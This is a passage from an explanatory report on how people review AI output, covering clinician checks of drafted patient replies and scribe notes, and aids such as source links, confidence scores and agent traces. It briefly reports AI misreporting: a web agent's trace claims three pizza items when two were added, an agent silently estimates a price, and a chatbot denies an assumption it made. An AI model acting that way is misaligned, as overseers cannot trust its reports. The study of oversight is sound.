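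An individual writer can't see this sameness, because it appears only when somebody reads many texts together. It may not be a problem. If every depot in a company puts up a similar fire notice, staff who change depots benefit. But an employer reading 40 job applications learns less about the applicants if they all have the same warmth and structure.

### Whether editing restores a writer's voice

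Baumler and colleagues tested whether people can make an AI draft sound like themselves. Their 81 participants chose tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They planned the details and wrote alone for some tasks. For others, a model turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes. Software then compared the style of the texts.

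Editing made the drafts more like the participant's own unaided writing and less like the model's. The edited text also moved closer to that person's style than to other people's, so participants did more than make it sound generally human. But it remained much closer to the model's style than to their own, and one person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's unaided writing.

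The participants mostly didn't notice the difference in style. They rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings matched the software's measurements only weakly. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone, and three to use the draft unedited. Those who chose to write alone were more worried than the others about unoriginal content, but were no more worried about style.

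Some edits removed well-known signs of AI writing, such as long dashes, while others reflected personal habits. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling and added religious language to eulogies. Some added their own clichés, including "She will forever be a part of our lives." An editor who cut that line because it appears on a list of AI faults would be removing the writer's own choice.

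It isn't certain whether the writers' judgments or the software's measurements of style were more accurate. The software may have measured features that the writers didn't care about, and it compared different kinds of text, such as vows and an apology, because nobody did the same task both ways. The details were fictitious and nobody received the texts. The researchers didn't ask any readers, so it is unknown whether a husband would hear at once that the vows don't sound like his wife or notice only that she mentioned the right beach.

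Baumler and colleagues cite research in which writers who cared about their voice were willing to use AI for planning but not for wording. This approach may protect their voice, but it exposes their ideas to anchoring. When the writer's opinion matters, it seems safer to write a rough version first. In the political experiment, the average distortion across 20 measures was 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it received bullet points, and 4.8 when it received a full paragraph to rewrite. To reduce the remaining distortion, the writer can keep her own version as the main text and copy in only the changes she wants.

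## How clinicians review drafted messages and notes

Most experiments on editing last about an hour, and nobody is harmed if a participant edits badly. Medicine provides evidence from daily work, because electronic patient records log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Clinicians use language models to draft replies to questions that patients send through a hospital's website or app. They also use *AI scribes*, which record a visit and draft the note for the patient's record. In both cases the clinician edits the draft and signs it.

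Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has felt dizzy since starting new blood pressure tablets (an invented example). The doctor sees her sway as she stands up. She doesn't want to stop the tablets, because her brother had a stroke. They agree that she will halve the dose, and that if she is still dizzy on Friday she will stop taking them and come back. The scribe drafts this note:

> Dizziness since starting new blood pressure tablets. Brother had a stroke. Plan: halve the dose, follow up if needed.

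Nothing in the note is false, but the scribe could not record the swaying because the doctor never mentioned it aloud. The brother's stroke looks like ordinary family history, though it is why the patient may keep taking tablets that make her dizzy. The scribe also reduced the agreement about Friday to "follow up if needed".

On Saturday she writes to ask whether to keep taking the half dose. A model working from the note may well draft a reply telling her to continue and to book an appointment if she gets worse. Her own doctor would probably remember what they had agreed, but a colleague covering his inbox would not know about it.

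*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Stanford that drafted replies using the patient's message, a few facts such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. If a doctor overlooks an omission when signing a note, it can therefore cause an error in a later reply.

The clinician may also know who actually wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 identified only 76 per cent of the messages that a parent or someone else had sent on a teenage patient's behalf.

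### The first studies of drafted replies

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When clinicians opened a message, they saw a GPT-4 draft with buttons to start from it or from a blank reply. On average, clinicians started from the draft 20 per cent of the time. That average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Judging by the published averages, about one in seven of all replies with an available draft began with it. Use varied by job, from 11 per cent among primary care nurses to 44 per cent among clinical pharmacists.

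Clinicians spent no less time on messages than before, but their average score for the mental load of the work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion fell too. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and people often feel positive about a new tool for a few weeks. Still, Garcia and colleagues may be right that editing is less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One clinician said the drafts helped with translating medical understanding into language for patients, a task the clinician had never noticed doing.

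Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied AI-drafted replies at UC San Diego in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. The 52 doctors who volunteered were randomly assigned to start using the drafts immediately or after three weeks, and 70 of their colleagues never received drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8 per cent and reply length by 17.9 per cent, but made no clear difference to writing time.

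Doctors spent only about six seconds longer reading per message. The increase probably came from having to read the draft as well as the patient's message, since reading time was measured until the doctor clicked to begin a reply. A Stanford clinician complained of having to read each draft before starting on the patient's request, in case the draft was unsuitable.

A rough calculation combining the two hospitals' figures shows why it is hard to save time this way. If drafts add six seconds of reading to every message and the clinician uses one draft in seven, each draft used has to save 42 seconds to break even. That is more than half of the roughly 70 seconds the San Diego doctors typically took to write a whole reply before the pilot.

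### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies show a similar pattern. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used 19.4 per cent of drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the figure from 12 to 20 per cent. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, which gave staff extra text to look at. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which seems to describe the same research, reports a saving of about 20 seconds per response but warns that reviewing and editing might cancel it.

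*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In hospitals that tried the drafts with real patients, few clinicians used them, almost all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found much higher use, at 58 per cent, in a Dutch university hospital, but the extra time clinicians spent reading offset the time they saved writing.

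Clinicians seem to reject drafts for reasons other than poor writing. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care doctors rated AI drafts above clinicians' real replies for communication and level with them for information, but more often called the drafts unhelpful or irrelevant. One possible reason is that safeguards restricted how confidently the system could give medical information, and a cautious draft may leave the doctor to answer the whole question.

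Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what doctors had written in 146,000 conversations. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that they often missed clinical context. Similarity to a doctor's reply is an imperfect measure of quality, because a draft that was better than the doctor's answer would also score poorly. The missing questions matter more. A doctor answering the woman with dizziness might ask whether it happens only when she stands up, but a reviewer can easily approve a draft without noticing that it contains no questions.

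### Drafts with planted errors

Logs record how often clinicians use drafts, but not whether they catch the mistakes in them. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors.

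On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Medical Economics reports that all but one of them "sent" at least one reply containing an error, and that some of the errors had serious implications for safety. The share the doctors caught was slightly smaller than the share of silent defects repaired by the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, though the two sets of errors may not have been equally hard to find.

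The simulation may make doctors look worse than they are. They had never met these patients, so they lacked knowledge that would expose some errors in practice. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which gave an attentive doctor plenty of reason to become suspicious. In practice, clinicians also discard most drafts, which limits the damage. A doctor in the San Diego pilot worried about missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload.

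Patients can't tell from a reply how carefully anyone has checked it. In San Diego, the software by default added a statement at the bottom of the draft that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The statement was there before the doctor read the draft, so it would look the same whether the doctor rewrote the reply or sent it without checking it.

### Whether the draft changes the advice

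Tai-Seale and colleagues print some drafts beside the replies doctors sent. One patient had written about a knee that had improved and an elbow that hurt. The draft expressed pleasure about the knee and suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee but explained that an X-ray of the elbow was unlikely to show much unless there had been a fall or a blow, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

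Another patient had asked about a medicine that the pharmacy had in only one dose. The draft offered to write a new prescription for that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The doctor instead raised a concern that the dose was fairly high and couldn't be split, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects. This reply, too, kept the draft's friendly remarks.

In both cases the draft influenced the tone, while the doctor decided the medical content. But two examples can't show how often this happens, and the researchers measured reply time and length, not the advice given. The simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that doctors sometimes send medical content they would not have written. That would fit the trials of faulty diagnostic advice and the tendency of editors to stay close to a draft. The simulation had no group replying without drafts, so it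 can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made on their own.

Drafts could also shift doctors' advice without containing an obvious error. Some San Diego doctors noticed that drafts often told patients to make an appointment. One welcomed this because it relieved the pressure to solve everything by message. Another, whose patients had several illnesses and difficult social circumstances, said they needed urgent help rather than a future appointment. A hospital could measure this effect by having doctors answer the same messages with and without drafts, then comparing how often their replies recommend an appointment.

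One San Diego doctor used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to patients the doctor didn't know well needed less tailoring. That is understandable, but doctors are also less able to notice what a draft lacks when they don't know the patient well.

### How much time AI scribes save

Estimates of the time scribes save tend to shrink as comparisons get stricter. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated visits, scribes cut the share of the visit spent on documentation by 69 per cent, though the visits were not significantly shorter. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared real visits with and without a scribe and found a 28 per cent reduction, or about 73 seconds a visit. In a Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers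 timed nine clinicians and recorded a 15 per cent fall, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes.

Part of any improvement over time may have causes other than the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while the time for colleagues who did not use the scribe fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe can therefore account for about 12 seconds of the scribe users' 30-second drop.

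Randomised trials address this problem by assigning scribes at random. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at UCLA, 238 doctors in 14 specialties used one of two scribes or worked as usual. 24x7 Magazine reports that one of the scribes, Nabla, reduced documentation time by nearly 10 per cent compared with usual practice. A second trial, led from the University of Wisconsin, introduced a scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day without loss of note quality. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software company gave them no funding.

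In a post republished by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health puts the time saved across the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He says some of these figures may be overestimates because they rely on the record system's own measure of activity.

As with messages, clinicians with scribes feel better by more than the time saved would suggest. A comparison of over 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found modest time savings, and one of its authors says in a Mass General Brigham release that these are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Time saved is also an ambiguous measure of success, because the clinician who saves the most may be signing notes without reading them.

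### What 1.47 and 3.45 per cent mean

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely quoted hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and omission rate of 3.45 per cent for AI-written clinical text. The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with different instructions and methods. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

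A hallucination was a sentence in the note with no basis in the transcript. An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. The researchers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last row below is calculated from their counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
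| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two rates have different denominators, and neither is a share of notes. There were 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, so the 1.47 per cent rate does not mean that about one note in 70 contains a hallucination. The omission rate looks low partly because its denominator includes everything said in the consultation, whether or not it belonged in a note.

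Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A reviewer who looks only for invented statements would therefore miss most of these major errors.

The overall rates also combine results from good and bad methods. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The best two experiments covered 25 notes each. One produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Human-written notes contain such mistakes too, with about one error and four omissions in the average note, according to earlier research that Asgari and colleagues cite.

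These figures are weak evidence of how the scribes now in use perform. The model dates from 2023, the researchers were testing prompts for their own product, and every experiment used the same 25 consultations. The experiments started from written transcripts, so they left out any mishearing by the software and any facts that nobody had said aloud, such as the dizzy patient's swaying. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 per cent for hallucination rates reported in studies of medical summaries, so the famous 1.47 per cent is the lowest of them.

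### Why omissions are harder to see

A note that doesn't mention chest pain gives its reader no reason to ask about it. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Omissions also take longer than hallucinations to check against the transcript. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript 110. A reviewer can check for a hallucination by taking a suspicious sentence in the note and looking for its source, but to be sure of finding every omission, she has to read the whole transcript and decide whether each sentence belongs in the note. A good note leaves out most of what people say, so she can't treat every missing sentence as a mistake.

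Clinicians may also miss an omission because they remember the visit. A doctor who has just seen the dizzy patient could read "follow up if needed" and think of Friday without noticing that the note doesn't mention it. Someone reading the note six months later has only the text. The doctor would be more likely to notice the omission if he wrote "Friday: stop and come back" before opening the draft and then checked the draft for it.

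Some hallucinations are similarly hard for later readers to correct. In 30 per cent of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues counted, the note negated something or reversed what the people in the room had said. The doctor who was there can correct "the patient will continue the tablets", but a pharmacist who reads "continue" in one sentence and "stop" in another can't tell which is right.

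### Errors left after signing

The rates above are for drafts that no clinician had edited, and review removes some errors. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But many of that software's errors are misheard words, which often look odd on the page. An AI scribe that selects and rewrites can omit an important fact and still produce a note that reads smoothly, so review may remove a smaller share of its errors.

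According to the review, researchers have seldom measured how much editing scribes' drafts require. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In the emergency department study, doctors using a scribe spent an average of just under three minutes per visit on all their documentation during the shift. Three minutes is enough time to read a note and fix what looks wrong, but hardly enough to compare it with everything people said during the visit.

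Doctors interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* mostly described their approach as "trust but verify". Some admitted they probably trusted the scribe more than they should. One assumed it had accurately recorded visits held in languages the doctor didn't speak, where the doctor could check the notes only against what they had seen, not what the patient had said. Others distrusted the scribe so much that they reviewed its notes at length and lost much of the time it was supposed to save. One doctor came to trust it more after learning its limits and working around them by combining its notes with their own.

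A hospital could estimate how many errors remain after clinicians review AI-drafted notes by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. Ratings of a note's quality are weaker evidence, because a rater who hasn't heard the visit can't tell what is missing.

### What carries over to other work

Clinicians are well placed to review drafts because they have years of training, are personally responsible for what they sign, read short texts, and were usually present at the visit. An office worker who asks for a summary of a report she hasn't read lacks that first-hand knowledge, like a doctor covering a colleague's inbox. If trained doctors miss two-thirds of planted errors in short messages, it would be unwise to assume that people who know their subject less well do better with longer texts.

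It is unclear how many more errors doctors catch when a patient could be hurt and the doctor could be blamed. The doctors who missed planted errors knew that no patient would receive the replies. The studies of daily work involved real responsibility, but they mostly measured use, time and well-being.

The low use of drafted replies probably depends on their length. A doctor can write a 60-word reply in about a minute, so discarding a poor draft loses almost no time. Someone with a poor draft of a 20-page report would need days to start again, and is likely to keep more of it. The time lost reading useless drafts should carry over to longer documents more easily than the low use does, and it grows with length.

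Many office workers use AI without any system that records what they do with the output. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that health professionals can do the same by opening a general chatbot in a browser, without any formal decision by their employer. Hospital logs don't cover that use, and health professionals may review the output less carefully than they would in an organised pilot.

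Hospitals can also control how much their staff have to review. Naito contrasts diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, whose caseload the institution controls, with patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit more than reviewers can read. Training and extra staff may be enough for hospitals, but patent offices, courts and journals will eventually fall behind if submissions keep growing faster than capacity. A hospital can still create unnecessary review for itself, as the New York system did by drafting replies to messages that nobody was going to answer.

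## Aids for the reviewer

Software can do some of a reviewer's work, such as finding the right page of a source or listing what a draft leaves out. It can also make people feel that somebody has already checked the draft.

Suppose a parish clerk asks a chatbot to summarise an engineer's 60-page survey of a sea wall. The summary includes the sentence "Contractors can repair the wall without closing the footpath." The engineer wrote that this is possible only if the work finishes before the October tides, but the council plans to start in November. An aid might show the clerk the survey paragraph that the sentence is based on, give reasons for the claim, or display the model's confidence. It might also have her state what she expects before she reads the summary, or provide an AI assistant to help her judge it.

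### Links to the source

Provenance is the record of which source or step each part of an output came from. An interface can show it by linking each claim to a source passage and highlighting that passage when the reviewer clicks. The clerk might need ten minutes to find one paragraph in 60 pages, but once the link takes her there, she can read it in ten seconds and see the condition about the tides. If the highlighting stops just before the word "if", though, she may miss the condition and trust the summary more than she did before.

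*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and reduced their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts caught more errors. Editing time could have fallen because they found errors faster or because they noticed fewer of them.

Farzi and colleagues also built a prototype of their own for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, recorded word for word, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. The prototype works in four steps:

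1. A language model goes through the transcript and lists every self-contained fact, with its page and line numbers.
2. A model compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. It assesses whether each citation in the summary supports the sentence it belongs to.
4. The lawyer clicks on a fact to open the testimony, then decides what to change.

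In one example, a summary gave the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but did not specify life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who checked only for the number would have missed the problem.

The second step deals with omissions, which ordinary links can't reveal because a missing sentence has no link. But a model also writes the list, and if it overlooks a witness taking back an earlier answer, the lawyer won't see that anything is missing. She could test the list by reading a few pages of the transcript and checking that it includes their main facts. Farzi and colleagues report no test of the prototype with lawyers, so it is unknown whether it helps them catch more errors.

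Even an accurate link may lead to the wrong evidence. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that answers food scientists' questions from a database of facts drawn from more than 155,000 papers. The chatbot's answer may misstate the retrieved facts, the software may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may be incomplete or wrong. A link from the answer to the retrieved facts mainly exposes misstatements. For example, when someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the software recognised "gout" but not "spinach" as something to look up, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table.

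The researchers then built an interface that shows the evidence before the answer. Users can open the original sentences, see how the software interpreted the question, correct the search and generate a new answer. Six people with food-science experience used it to trace some discrepancies to their causes. They also recognised gaps in the database from their own knowledge, but they had no way to verify an answer when a fact was missing from both the retrieved evidence and what they knew. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the interface improved their checking.

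### Explanations and confidence signals

An explanation is meant to let a reviewer find the step where the reasoning fails. The chatbot might explain that contractors can reach the sea wall from the beach, so walkers can keep using the path. That sounds sensible and may be true, but it gives the clerk no reason to think about tides.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations and numerical confidence scores often failed to help people decide when to rely on a model. These aids sometimes increased overreliance, especially when the model was confidently wrong. Explanations helped in the large mazes, where they were easy to test, but did harm in the data-extraction study, where they mostly gave reasons to accept the model's answer.

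A confidence signal is meant to show a reviewer where to look first. Software can prompt the model to rate its confidence in an answer, or repeat the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Either signal is useful only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

Shi and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones for two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, and Gemini's about 68 per cent, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers will therefore find errors sooner than one who checks at random, but can't safely skip the confident ones. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration on average but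 did not reliably improve that separation.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also fail to reveal an error, because the model can make the same mistake every time. In one set of tasks, Sonnet and human judges decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. In 39 cases, Sonnet approved an unsafe instruction in all five of its answers, while the human judges correctly refused it. A reviewer who treated agreement between the five answers as a safety check would have missed all 39 errors.

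### Answering before seeing the output

*Cognitive forcing functions* are techniques meant to make people think before a machine's answer can influence them. They may involve delaying the answer, asking for the person's own judgement first, or prompting the person to consider risks and alternatives. The best-known study of these techniques, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that they can reduce overreliance. Shi and colleagues class them among the approaches that have worked better than standard explanations and confidence scores.

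Later studies suggest that answering first offers only partial protection. The dermatologists and the people in the political writing experiment gave their own answers first, but often ended up with the AI's version anyway. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's version first, so participants might have done even worse without answering first. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found that doctors improved with both.

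Answering first also takes time. If the clerk had to summarise the survey herself before reading the chatbot's summary, she would not need the chatbot. She could write one line about the point that matters most, such as "The path is probably shut for part of the winter." The sentence about the footpath would then conflict with her note, giving her a reason to open the survey.

Another option is to show people the evidence but withhold the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. This saves them searching and leaves the judgement to them. This approach suits questions with a short answer, such as whether a claim is true. It is harder to apply to a finished letter or report, because the reviewer has to read the output itself.

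### Short written provocations

A *provocation* is a brief critique that appears beside an AI suggestion and points out a risk, limitation or alternative. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested provocations with 24 people who used an AI tool to shortlist either charities applying for grants or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria and ranked the entries by them. Half of the participants also saw a provocation under each suggested criterion. For example, one provocation was a warning that a criterion might exclude grants that benefit children indirectly.

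As participants thought aloud, the provocations clearly made some of them think. One person, who knew little about charities, realised that a new charity may not have had time to build a record of success. Others added criteria or noticed that the data lacked something they needed. Even a provocation that seemed irrelevant could make someone work out what was relevant.

The numerical results were less encouraging. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists, but the differences could be due to chance. The median overlap between their lists was 0.30 for charities and 0.55 for films, compared with 0.47 and 0.77 in the other group (1 means identical lists). The two groups took almost the same number of actions in the tool (155 and 152), and their overall scores for reflection and trust did not clearly differ.

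Contrary to the purpose of the provocations, people who received them agreed less that they had considered that the AI's suggestions could be wrong, with an average rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for those without. They also felt more strongly that the system provided security. They may have taken the criticism as a sign that the system had already examined its own suggestions. But with only 12 people in each group and more than 30 questions, a few such differences would be likely to arise by chance.

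Drosos and colleagues also saw signs that people would tire of provocations. One participant, who was used to ignoring warning text, said they would ignore vague provocations too. People who knew a subject well learned little from obvious ones. In the sea wall example, the clerk could easily ignore "Consider whether conditions may apply", but could look up the answer to "Does the survey allow the path to stay open in November?"

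### An AI assistant that helps to judge

In the largest of these studies, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a claim about a culture was true, or whether a robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The researchers treated the most common answer in each group of three as a committee's verdict.

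In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order without confidence scores, so that people would not simply choose the model's top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person.

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 per cent of items. They were right on 61.7 per cent when Sonnet suggested answers and 64.5 per cent when Gemini divided the tasks. On average, assistance seems to have made little difference.

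The results change when the items are split by whether the model's own answer was right. When Sonnet was wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with its suggestions. When Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The table converts the published percentages into correct verdicts per 1,000 items, without help and then with it. Some totals are off by one because of rounding.

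| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Divided tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model got wrong | 347 | 366 |
| Committee right on those items | 127 → 71 | 132 → 80 |
| Committee right on the other items | 498 → 545 | 493 → 565 |
| Committee right overall | 625 → 617 | 625 → 645 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, committees reached about 56 fewer correct verdicts on items Sonnet had got wrong and about 47 more on items it had got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. With Gemini's divided tasks, the gain was larger than the loss. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement of two percentage points and miss that committees were correcting about 40 per cent fewer of Gemini's errors.

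The gains are useful if people are meant to reach as many correct verdicts as possible, but much less useful if they are meant to catch the model's mistakes, because the model's correct answers would have stood without review. Committees with Sonnet's suggestions were also less accurate than Sonnet alone, which was right on 65.3 per cent of items. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused as unsafe, committee accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with suggested answers and to 84.9 per cent with divided tasks.

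Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the judgements in separate online studies, and it is not clear from their records that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result. The model answers they used for scoring were not always the advice that people saw. They chose tasks that models often got wrong, and other tasks would give different totals. Still, corrections fell by a similar amount with two models and two kinds of assistance.

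### How assistance spread the model's errors

Offering alternatives did little to stop people from following the model. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. In those cases, only 11 per cent of people who chose from the list picked the right answer in the deception tasks, and 16 per cent did so when choosing between two chatbot replies.

In one deception task, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". It chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about gender, it replied that it had no such information. The correct verdict was "deceptive", and all three people without help chose it. With Sonnet's suggestions, two of the three judged the reply honest. Sonnet had listed the right interpretation as something "one could argue", but had stated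 the wrong one as fact.

Tasks were divided into smaller questions to bring in people's own knowledge, but in the tasks about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of these questions. People therefore mostly reviewed a series of AI answers instead of one, and each answer shaped how they saw the next.

The unassisted judgements were still valuable. If someone could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the committee, accuracy would rise to 78 per cent. Pairing a model with people also helped more than pairing it with another model, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items. But nobody knows how to choose that reliably. Across 260 combinations of models, people and confidence measures, the best available rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources used alone.

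A more modest use is to compare a person's verdict with the model's and look for further evidence where they differ. In these data, Sonnet and the unassisted committees would have disagreed on at least 282 of every 1,000 items, and those disagreements would have included at least 127 of Sonnet's 347 errors. This would miss errors that both made in the same way, and it works only if people give their verdicts before they see the model's.

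### Following what an agent did

Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the result may depend on dozens of steps. Many agents provide a *trace*, a record of their plans, actions and reasons, sometimes with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web through an interface called Magentic-UI.

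In one study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting tuna recipes in five of ten, and working out the saving from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another person believed an entry in the trace that the agent had added three items to the pizza order, though only two were in the basket.

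Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer, but a shorter record can also mislead. The researchers next tried three kinds of hand-made summary of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account linking each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong results recognised | All results judged correctly | Average time |
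|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 sec |
| Linked account | 52% | 63% | 390 sec |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 sec |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks. People's remarks help explain the flowchart's low score. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable list of steps can include "find the child's price" without showing that the agent guessed the price.

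In the last study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant screenshot and text, and could also open the website itself. They judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
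|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 sec | 230 sec |
| Average confidence (out of 7) when they missed one | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. With the new one, they found errors about 40 seconds sooner but were also more confident when they missed them. The study was too small to give precise estimates, and the time saving could be due to chance. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

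The higher confidence may have come partly from green ticks beside the requirements, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect made people too sure. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got one if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A reviewer who counts the ticks as evidence is checking the agent's work against the agent's own claims.

The list of assumptions was more promising. An agent may assume, for example, that nobody in a family qualifies for a local resident's discount. The person who asked can often judge this at once, but may never find it among dozens of steps. Participants also wanted to see what the agent had failed to find and which sources it had not opened. A reviewer can ask any agent for a list of its assumptions. The list will leave out any the agent doesn't recognise, so it should be a starting point for checks.

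A display also can't determine what the person wants. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Someone who received five of the six tuna recipes decided five were enough. Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the result. An agent's list of requirements comes from the original request, so it can show every item as complete even after the person has changed their mind. People therefore need to be able to edit the list as well as read it.

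### Which aids make checking cheaper

An aid makes an independent check easier if it leads the reviewer more quickly to evidence that the model did not write. Examples include links to the original passage, page and line numbers for missing facts, an agent's links to the websites it used, and evidence shown without a verdict. Someone still has to open the links, because unopened links may raise trust without anything having been checked.

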